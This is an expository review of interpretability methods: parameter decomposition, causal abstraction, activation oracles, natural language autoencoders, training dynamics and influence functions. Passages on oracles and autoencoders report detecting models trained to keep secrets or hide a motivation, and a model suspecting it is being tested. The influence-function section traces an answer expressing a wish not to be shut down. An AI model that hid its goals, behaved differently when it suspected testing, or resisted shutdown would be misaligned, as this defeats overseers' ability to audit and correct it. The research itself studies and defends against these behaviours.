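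Weights also depend on data, because training data shaped them and deciding which pieces of them matter requires running the network on inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey show how much the inputs matter. They ran an ordinary decomposition on two prompts, the openings of common lines of Python code. The pieces reproduced the model's answers to both prompts, but removing them badly disrupted its predictions on other text, because two prompts don't determine what a piece should do elsewhere. They fixed this by also training the decomposition on ordinary text, where one large leftover component could handle everything the two prompts did not use.

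Reading weights without data can mislead. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the direct connections between latents in their replacement model from its weights alone. For a latent that makes the model name a game, many of the strongest connections were to latents for unrelated concepts. Those latents rarely or never fire with it, so the connections have no effect in practice. More of the top connections made sense after the researchers accounted for how often latents were active together.

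The better argument for decomposing weights is that it limits explanations to functions the original architecture could compute. Any combination of parameter components is a set of weights the original network could have had, whereas a transcoder can learn functions the architecture could not compute. Requiring the components to sum to the original weights does less to ensure a complete explanation than it may seem to, because a leftover component can contain everything nobody understands, much like an error term in an attribution graph.

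Supporters of parameter decomposition sometimes go further and treat mechanisms as fundamental and features as derivative. They define a feature as whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism. This usefully excludes properties that a probe can read but the network never uses. But a critic can instead define a mechanism as a set of connections between features, and the definitions alone give no reason to prefer either one. The choice has to depend on which unit better explains real models.

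### Cost, settings and legibility

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of compute required. Attribution graphs also need a transcoder that takes a lot of compute to train, but researchers have trained one for a commercial model, while the largest model to undergo full parameter decomposition has 67 million parameters. One response is to decompose only what a given task needs. Vigouroux and Sharkey isolated the subcomponents that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, with about 7% of the compute used for the full decomposition. A model made only of these 1,638 subcomponents still handled CSS fairly well but failed on other languages. In a 12-layer model, they exchanged the outputs of two pairs of subcomponents, which swapped "np" and "pd", the abbreviations Python programmers use for two software libraries, with little effect on other text.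 However, a short memorised phrase is an easy target, and decomposing only what a task needs can miss mechanisms nobody thought to look for, which a full decomposition might find.

The results also depend on many settings. Braun and colleagues listed robustness to settings among the things APD needed to improve. VPD has five losses to balance, and Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that they chose the best ones. The strength of the adversary is especially hard to choose. With 20 steps of search, the adversary could make the model's predictions diverge from the original by 0.83, where 0 means no difference. With 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Some subcomponents classified as unimportant can therefore change the output drastically in the right combination. But demanding complete robustness would be a mistake, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from parts of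 the network that do almost nothing on a given input, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much robustness is enough.

It is also unclear whether the components are easier to interpret than latents. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did about as well with subcomponents as with the latents of ordinarily trained transcoders, but only after the researchers discarded low importance values. Some subcomponents had two unrelated functions, one when the activation along v was positive and another when it was negative. The same problem led others to count the two poles of a neuron separately.

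Circuits made of subcomponents can be large as well. For predicting a closing angle bracket after "< u", the pruned graph had 162 nodes. For "< u , v", an easier test gave a graph of only 14 nodes, but that graph failed completely against the adversary. It still identified useful parts, since removing two of its subcomponents from the original model cut the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046.

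Understanding a component should make it possible to edit the model precisely, but the results are modest. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional finetuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. They had also picked the task because a few subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons.

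The complaint about lists of features also partly applies to VPD. Its graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given prompt, but not the function that turns the first one's activity into the second's. That function passes through the neurons of the MLP, where many subcomponents can interact at once. Early results from Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, though the researchers consider the evidence far from definitive.

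## High-level variables, training history and training data as the unit

All the units so far come from dividing a network into parts and asking what each part does. A researcher can also start with an algorithm or a mental state and look for it in the network. Other researchers explain a finished network by the stages of its training or the examples it learned from.

### Causal abstraction

In causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2021, the unit is a variable in a high-level algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its variables with some part of the network, and checks whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable. The part can be a neuron, a subspace or anything else the researcher can intervene on.

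Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher hypothesizes that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. An interchange intervention tests this with a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (6, 3, 9). On the source, S is 9. If the researcher runs the hypothesized algorithm on the base but sets S to 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replacing the activations thought to hold S with those from the source run. If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis passes on this pair. If those activations held only b, the network would output 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

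The procedure is activation patching with a stricter test. The network's output must match the exact answer the algorithm predicts, not just change. Here that answer is 12, which the network does not normally give for either input.

The researcher still has to find the right part. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains a projection P onto a subspace so that the following swap works as often as possible:

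h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

This flexibility is also a weakness. Suppose one layer stores the three numbers as h = (a, b, c) and the next adds them in one step. The network never computes S = a + b, but swapping the component along (1, 1, 0) turns (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3), which sums to 12, as the hypothesis predicts. A rival algorithm that first computes T = b + c predicts 1 + 12 = 13, because T is 12 on the source. Swapping along (0, 1, 1) gives (1, 5.5, 6.5), which sums to 13. Both algorithms would score 100%, although the network uses neither. A perfect score therefore shows only that researchers can treat the network as if it had the variable. To conclude more, they have to test rival algorithms too, and preferably limit in advance where the variable may be.

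### Fillers and roles

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose a more specific high-level unit. They start from a problem with representing a sentence as a sum of directions. If each word has one direction, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. A network could have different directions for "cats" as subject and "cats" as object, but it would then need a separate direction for every combination of word and position.

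Their unit is a pair consisting of a filler (an element, such as "cats") and a role (its position, such as subject). Each has its own vector, and the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, binds the two together. Give "cats" the vector (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1), and give the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). If we leave out the verb and add up the pairs, the two sentences become different matrices:

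cats chase dogs = [1, 0; 0, 1]

dogs chase cats = [0, 1; 1, 0]

In a real network the vectors are longer, and a further linear map mixes the entries, so the pattern isn't visible in the raw numbers:

h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The researcher chooses the fillers and roles, and training finds the values of f, r, W and b that bring the formula's output closest to the network's activations. To test the formula, the researcher replaces the activations with its output and checks whether the network still gives the right answers.

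McCoy and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They replaced the representations of the problem at every layer, but not those of the instructions. With the best choice of roles, accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. The formula did not succeed just because it had many adjustable numbers, since in smaller networks that manipulated lists of letters, a scheme with 729 possible roles did worse than one with 21.

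They also edited single pairs. As the model computed −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time, and the average over 31 types was 90.3%. These edits are calculated from the formula, whereas an interchange intervention copies activations from another input. In another test, they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, and the model behaved as if it had read the altered sentence. Moving a word usually required edits at other tokens as well, so examining one token at a time would have missed part of the structure.

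On every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, the formula also predicted the vectors of many pairs that the researchers had left out when fitting it. It couldn't have done so if the model stored each pair as an unrelated direction. This challenges sparse autoencoders, whose latents have no built-in way to show that cats-as-subject and cats-as-object share a filler.

However, the researchers chose the roles by hand for short, formulaic problems, and it is unclear which roles would suit ordinary conversation. A good fit also shows only that the formula contains what the network needs, and it might contain more. In one experiment, a decoder trained on GPT-OSS's activations at full stops reconstructed the preceding sentence 71% of the time from the real activations and 96% of the time from the formula's version of them. McCoy and colleagues infer that the network follows the symbolic pattern imperfectly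 and that the formula removes the imperfections. That is plausible, but it means the formula's version can be more regular than the activations it replaces. The researchers do not claim to know how the network computes these structures.

### Traits and propositional attitudes

Other high-level units are traits that people already have words for, such as honesty. *Representation Engineering*, by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), looks for these traits in the activity of a whole layer. A researcher runs a model on pairs of prompts that differ in the trait, for example by telling it to be honest or dishonest, and finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most. Projecting new activations onto this direction gives a reading of the trait. The same kind of contrast can also steer a model, and in one test it raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 36% to 54% on TruthfulQA, a set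 of questions that invite common misconceptions.

The researcher chooses the direction's name. Prompts that ask for honesty and dishonesty may also differ in tone, or in whether the model is playing a character, and the direction will pick up those differences too. Even a perfect measurement of honesty would not show which statement the model takes to be false.

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that explanations should be stated in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. A list of active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The explanation must also specify the attitude, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its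 goal.

Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, proposes thought logging as a task for the field: building a system that records another system's most important attitudes over time. The log of a chess program might include the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He expects to find attitudes that are active at a given moment in the activations, and standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in the weights.

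Chalmers draws on philosophical theories of mental representation for two tests of what a state represents. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to use principles, it represents whatever the behaviour it drives is directed at. Probes rely mainly on information principles and interventions mainly on use principles, and Chalmers regards neither as sufficient alone. For example, researchers edited the language model GPT-J so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not complete the sentence with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit passed a test of use but did not produce anything much like a belief.

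The best case Chalmers describes combines the two tests. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, and a probe could read from its activations whether a given square held a black piece. When they changed the activations so that the probe read white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. But a probe needs labelled examples. Researchers can label Othello boards because they know where the pieces are, whereas nobody has a comparable list of a language model's goals. Chalmers finds that existing methods mostly concern belief and do not obviously extend to goals or probabilities.

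Chalmers defines generalised attitudes that even a thermostat has, since it represents the temperature and has a target. This is a reply to the possible objection that networks have no beliefs or goals because these require a mind, and it keeps the research independent of the debate about AI minds. But because such simple systems qualify, finding a generalised goal in a model would not by itself show that the model pursues it as persistently and flexibly as a person would.

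### Models that describe activations

Activation oracles come closer to a thought log. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues start from a copy of the model under study. They put placeholder tokens in the copy's prompt and add an activation vector v to the copy's own activation h at each placeholder:

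h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers, but it discards the length of v, so the oracle can't detect anything the network encodes only in that length. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words before or after the point the activations came from.

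The tests used models that other researchers had finetuned to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The secrets weren't in the text that produced the activations, so the oracle could not have found them by reconstructing the prompt. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle.

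If an oracle doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that the activation doesn't represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and examines oracles that miss particular concepts. Positive answers have problems too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, and finds that an oracle's stated confidence can be almost no guide to whether it is right.

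*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder, which, unlike an oracle, does not need training questions with known answers. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a passage of text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. The pair is trained to make the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² small. A sparse autoencoder has the same basic design, but uses a list of latents instead of English text. The natural language autoencoders evaluated in the paper recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

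Researchers can test a description by editing it. Given the first line of a couplet about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words too, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and the edit succeeded about half the time. In Chalmers's terms, the description passed a test of use, though not a very precise one.

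*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test on a model that the researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. The motivation produced dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated auditors with a natural language autoencoder identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools.

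### Whether a description is true

The training objective rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can use, even if they are false. If the verbaliser wrote "cat" for every text about dogs, and the reconstructor learned to read "cat" as dog, the reconstruction would be perfect. Ordinary autoencoders have the same identifiability problem. To make the descriptions readable, researchers first train both models on Claude's summaries of the text that the activations came from.

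*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much depends on those summaries by comparing two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one with initial summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. But a language model that checked the descriptions against the original texts judged 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims implausible. The first also did poorly, with only 7.6% of its claims judged plausible, down from 21% before the main stage of training.

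Another experiment helps explain this. When the experimenters had Claude work a love of Carthage into every summary, training removed nearly all of it because it did not help the reconstructor. Training therefore removes useless statements, but a false statement can be useful if it is false in a consistent way. Most of the useful information seems to be in the final paragraph of a description, which usually quotes the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained on that paragraph alone explained 67% of the variance.

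These figures come from a small model with less training data than Anthropic used. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 does better. Its claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for specific entities and 24% for details. Yet it reconstructed activations less well than the Qwen autoencoder, at 61%, so the reconstruction score is a poor measure of truth even across autoencoders. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods.

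Descriptions can be checked against the text for claims about the text, but there is no such record for claims about what a model believes. Anthropic found that descriptions suggested Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewriting tests to be more realistic lowered the rate. Both results are what we would expect if the descriptions track suspicion. However, the verbaliser is itself a language model, and it might infer from traces of an artificial prompt that the text is a test, even if the model under study did not. Changing the supposed belief and seeing whether behaviour changes gives better evidence. The blackmail experiment included a check of this kind, which removed test-related J-lens directions.

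### Stages of training

Some structures, such as Cammarata's neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself", make sense only to someone who knows how they arose. Developmental interpretability generalises this idea. Its unit is a stage of training in which the network acquires or replaces a structure. Researchers save copies of the network as it trains and compare them.

The clearest example is in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon answered those pairs correctly but did badly on the rest for thousands of passes through the data, then improved abruptly. Nanda and colleagues had worked out the final algorithm, which uses rotations around circles, so they could measure how much each saved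 copy of the network relied on it. The network memorised its training pairs in about the first 1,400 passes. It gradually built the circuit for the algorithm until about pass 9,400, and it cleared away the memorised answers and started to do well on new pairs only after that.

The boundaries between stages therefore depend on what one measures. Accuracy on new pairs changed suddenly, although the circuit had been forming slowly for thousands of passes. The researchers could use the more informative measure only because they already understood the circuit.

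A more general measure comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights behave alike. Take the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

and λ is called the local learning coefficient. (Some cases have an extra logarithmic factor.) With a single weight w and the loss w², the range of acceptable weights is 2ε^½, so λ is ½. With the loss w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, the range is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. If we make ε 10,000 times smaller, the first range shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. A low coefficient means that many settings do about equally well. Researchers estimate it for each saved copy by sampling nearby weights, and treat marked changes as possible boundaries between stages. But one number for the whole network can't show what changed, so they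 still need circuits or features to interpret a stage. They also need the saved copies, which companies seldom release for their largest models.

### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want to derive such patterns from the equations of training, a programme they call learning mechanics. It studies the dynamics of training and aggregate statistics, such as the average error, rather than individual components. They point out that researchers can record every weight and gradient, but training is still difficult to understand because so many quantities interact.

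One of their five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging is the existence of cases that mathematicians can solve exactly, including deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. The smallest has two weights, a and b, and computes abx when the right answer is sx. If a and b start out equal and training takes very small steps to reduce the squared error, the product u = ab grows at the rate

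du/dt = 2u(s − u)

in suitable units of time. Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Now suppose a network learns two independent patterns like this, a strong one with s = 3 and a weak one with s = 1, both starting from u = 0.000001. The strong pattern is half learned at time 2.5, when the weak one has reached about 0.01% of its final value. The weak one is half learned only at time 6.9. An observer would see two separate stages, although a single smooth equation governs both.

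Real networks are much harder to solve, and for them the programme relies partly on empirical laws. In 2020, for example, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power of its number of parameters. Their exponent was about 0.076, which means that a model with ten times as many parameters has about 16% lower loss, provided data and compute are not the limit.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to help each other. They deliberately leave out detail, arguing that a map as large as the world would be useless. This is reasonable for a theory of learning, but an auditor can't use a scaling law to find out whether a particular model has a backdoor. Most of the practical benefits are also still to come. By their own account, theory plays little part in everyday deep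 learning practice.

### Training examples

An auditor who wants to know why a model behaves oddly may be better served by the examples that taught it to. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how the model would have differed if one example had counted for slightly more or less. If a model's weights θ minimise the average loss L over n examples, giving an example z a small extra weight ε changes θ at the rate

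dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Multiplying the result by the gradient of a behaviour, such as the probability of a particular answer, gives the example's influence on that behaviour. Setting ε to −1/n approximates removing the example.

For instance, let the model be a single number θ fitted to the data 2, 3 and 10, with the loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 5, and H is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, so the formula predicts that removing it will change θ by −5/3, to 3.33. Refitting without it actually gives the mean of 2 and 3, which is 2.5. The estimate is poor because removing one example out of three is a large change. With a thousand examples, the predicted change would be only 0.1% too small.

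In a language model, H would have billions of rows, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). One of the answers they traced to training data expressed a wish not to be shut down. The most influential passages for a model with 810 million parameters mainly shared words with the answer, while those for the largest model shared its themes, such as survival and machines with humanlike emotions. But influence could also depend on the order of phrases. When the researchers reversed the key phrases in a training passage, its influence fell to nearly zero.

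The formula for influence scores assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is generally not true of large networks. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for neural networks, the scores are often a poor match for the effect of retraining without an example. They better match the effect of adjusting the finished model while keeping it close to its current weights and predictions. Influence scores are therefore more reliable for finding examples to inspect than for predicting the effect of removing them from training. They also don't show what mechanism the examples produced.

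Other methods can also lead researchers to the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. This led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. The data was a good explanation here because the faulty examples existed and developers could fix them. But Anthropic warns that the data behind a hidden motivation might be extremely rare, or that there might be no specific examples responsible for it.

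## Conflicting accounts and the question of one correct decomposition

The two explanations for Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian are compatible. The model seemed fixated on the user's native language, and it acquired this apparent fixation from half-translated training examples. Other explanations compete, such as those for why the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were hard to interpret. If Cammarata is right that a poor architecture made them so, then superposition was not the main reason.

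### Three relations between accounts

Accounts in different units can translate into each other, answer different questions or contradict each other.

In the earlier example, two neurons respond to the sum and the difference of two features, u = x + y and v = x − y. The account in neurons can be translated into the account in features without losing information, since x = (u + v)/2 and y = (u − v)/2. Interventions can be translated too, but a simple intervention in one account can become complicated in the other. If x = 3 and y = 1, the neurons are at 4 and 2. Removing feature x requires changing both neurons, to 1 and −1. Setting only the first neuron to zero changes both features, to 1 and −1. Two researchers could agree about everything in this network and still prefer different units because they want to make different changes.

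Some translations work in only one direction. For example, the values of a and b determine their sum but cannot be recovered from it. Other translations are incomplete. In the stitching experiments, large dictionaries contained latents with no counterpart in small ones, so an account in the smaller dictionary's latents leaves something out.

Accounts may seem to conflict when they answer different questions. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, distinguish semantic interpretation (what properties a model represents) from algorithmic interpretation (what operations it performs on them). Joshi and colleagues make a further distinction using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Its three rungs concern whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a change would have altered the outcome in a particular case. "This direction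 predicts refusal" and "changing this direction has no effect on refusal" are on different rungs, so both can be true.

A researcher can find out which relation holds by turning both accounts into predictions about interventions on the same network. Each account should specify the behaviour and inputs it covers, and what will happen when someone changes particular activations or weights. If the predictions never concern the same intervention and result, the accounts answer different questions. If a fixed rule converts every intervention in one account into an intervention in the other, and the predicted results always match, one account is a translation of the other. If the predictions differ for some intervention, the accounts contradict each other, and running that intervention should show that at least one is wrong.

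The researcher has to fix the rule for translating between the accounts in advance and check it on new inputs. If the researcher has enough freedom to choose the rule, almost any two accounts will look like translations of each other, just as a trained projection in causal abstraction can make a network appear to use an algorithm it doesn't use. The experiment that would separate the accounts may also be one that nobody can run yet. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet. Until someone can run the experiment, the researcher should report both accounts as candidates.

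### Addition on a circle

Small networks that do arithmetic are the best subjects for this test, because researchers understand the task completely and have already described the networks using several units of analysis. Most of this work dates from before 2025, and the networks are far smaller than language models.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied the network from the previous section that adds a and b and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. It places each number on a few circles. On a circle with frequency k, let w = 360° × k/113, so that a sits at the angle wa. The network can then find the position of the sum from two standard identities:

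cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Adding the numbers has become a rotation, and the remainder needs no separate step because a full turn leads back to the start. Using the cosine identity once more, the network gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

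One circle is enough in principle, but with 113 numbers the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise could produce a mistake. Adding the scores from several circles widens the gap. In a seven-day week, for example, five days after day 3 is day 1. With k = 1 alone, day 1 scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. Adding the scores for k = 2 gives day 1 a total of 2 and the best wrong day 0.40. With k = 3 as well, day 1 gets 3 and every other day gets −0.5.

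So far this is an account in directions. It specifies which quantities the network represents and predicts what it will answer. It doesn't explain how the network multiplies cos(wa) by cos(wb), which no linear operation can do. For that we need the neurons. Suppose, as a simplification, that a neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. If one neuron receives the sum of two quantities p and q, and another receives their difference, then

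(p + q)² − (p − q)² = 4pq

so the next layer can get the product by subtracting one neuron's activation from the other's. Real ReLU neurons can approximate this in groups.

The neurons also matter because a different algorithm can use the same circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) gives names to two types of circuit for modular addition. The clock multiplies coordinates as above. The pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. If their angles are α and β, the midpoint is

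cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, up to a half-turn, and a further nonlinear step can recover the full angle. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are on the circle. For angles of 10° and 50° the distance is 0.94, while for 10° and 170° it is only 0.17, which leaves a much weaker signal. A researcher can therefore tell the clock from the pizza by checking whether a network's scores on a given circle depend on the difference between a and b. The claims that a network uses a clock and that it uses a pizza contradict each other when they are about the same circle, even though both are compatible with the account in directions. Two networks could differ in which one they use.

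The stages of training explain why the network has this algorithm. According to work that Barez and colleagues review, the circuit that memorises answers competes with the circuit that computes them. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, favours whichever circuit produces the same outputs more efficiently. Later experiments confirmed predictions from this account, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorising when researchers continue training it on too few examples. Other researchers could induce or prevent the sudden improvement by controlling the size of the initial weights. Nobody could deduce any of this from the finished circuit, and knowing about the competition isn't enough to tell whether the winning circuit uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

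### The dispute over group multiplication

Adding remainders is a special case of combining the elements of a group. A larger example is S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Multiplying two rearrangements means performing one after the other, and the order matters.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn such tasks through representations, which in this context are rules that assign a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh). The network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them with its ReLU neurons, and converts the result into a score for each answer:

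score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹))

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. If the matrices are rotations, the trace is twice the cosine of an angle, and the formula reduces to the trigonometric one. For S₅, each matrix in one suitable set has a trace equal to the number of objects left in place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer with two objects swapped scores 2.

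The algorithm passed demanding tests. In one S₅ network, removing the parts of the output that it predicts raised the loss from about 0.0000001 to 21, far worse than the 4.8 expected from guessing among the 120 answers. Keeping only those parts lowered the loss below its original value. But they accounted for just 59% of the variance in that network's output scores, leaving the rest unexplained, compared with 95–98% in four networks that did addition modulo 113.

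In the same year, Stander and colleagues described a different algorithm for the same problem in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). It relies on subgroups, such as the 24 rearrangements in S₅ that leave the fifth object in place, and on their cosets, which are copies of a subgroup shifted by some element. For example, the rearrangements that send the fifth object to the second position form one coset. A network can identify which coset contains the answer for each of several subgroups, then combine the results until only one rearrangement is left.

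Both accounts could fit because cosets and matrices are closely related. One can write a rearrangement as a matrix of zeros and ones, in which the entry in row k and column i is 1 if object i goes to position k. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement, so they form a representation. Each entry also records whether the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. A researcher who finds these entries in a network's activations can therefore describe them in terms of either matrices or cosets, and the two descriptions are equivalent. The accounts do conflict over whether the network performs general matrix multiplication or tests for membership in cosets, and this leads to different predictions about what individual neurons do.

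*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that both earlier papers missed much of the networks' internal structure, and gives an explanation that includes this structure and unifies the two accounts. It checks the explanation with compact proofs, which are mathematical guarantees of a network's accuracy that take less computation than trying every input. A proof can be compact only if the explanation behind it captures enough of what the network does. The explanation passed this check for a large fraction of the networks, but many of the others did not fit it at all.

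I think that last result matters as much as the unification.

That last result means there may be no single account of how networks multiply group elements, even for one task and one architecture. Two groups of researchers could give different accounts and each be right about the networks they trained.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the idea of cosets to clocks and pizzas. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem about remainders into smaller ones. To add 7 and 9 on a 12-hour clock, one can work out that the answer leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4, and only 4 o'clock fits both. A prime number such as 113 can't be split this way, so exact cosets don't help. But a neuron can respond strongly to numbers that are close together on its circle and progressively less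 to those farther away, which makes an approximate coset. The paper found that this description fitted all the architectures it tested, and it compares clocks and pizzas to different machine code compiled from one program. The two circuits still contradict each other as accounts of how a particular network computes, and they agree only in a more abstract description that leaves out this difference.

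### How many explanations fit one network

In the arithmetic cases, researchers compared two or three explanations that someone had thought of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead listed every explanation of certain kinds. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Then they searched for explanations in two ways.

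First, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran each possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

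As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. The circuit-first counts are too low because the researchers left out the densest circuits to save computation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off at about four gates. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

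Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but differ in the algorithm or its location. Many of the explanations they found are incompatible in this sense, but some disagree about very little. In one of their XOR networks, the output neuron receives inputs from two neurons, P and Q. Its behavior fits both the gate "not P" and the gate "Q and not P". These gates differ only when P and Q are both 0, which doesn't happen on any of the four possible inputs. A researcher could rule out one of the gates by forcing both neurons to 0.

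*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher sets one node to 0 and keeps the other, the output is still correct, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass the usual test of faithfulness. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because {A} and {B} are the same size and symmetric. But if X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 while the circuit {B} predicts 0, which rules out {B}. Setting B to 1 instead rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} passes both tests.

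Hu and colleagues describe neuroscientists using the same approach on mice preparing to move. Both halves of one brain region carried the preparatory activity. When the researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the end of the delay. The two halves are partly redundant and each can restore the other, which silencing only one half could not have established.

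The XOR results are thus evidence more against the criteria researchers normally use than against the possibility of a unique explanation. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and some backup pathways operate only in certain contexts. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether researchers should insist on a unique explanation. An explanation that lets researchers predict and control the network may be enough, even if it isn't the only one.

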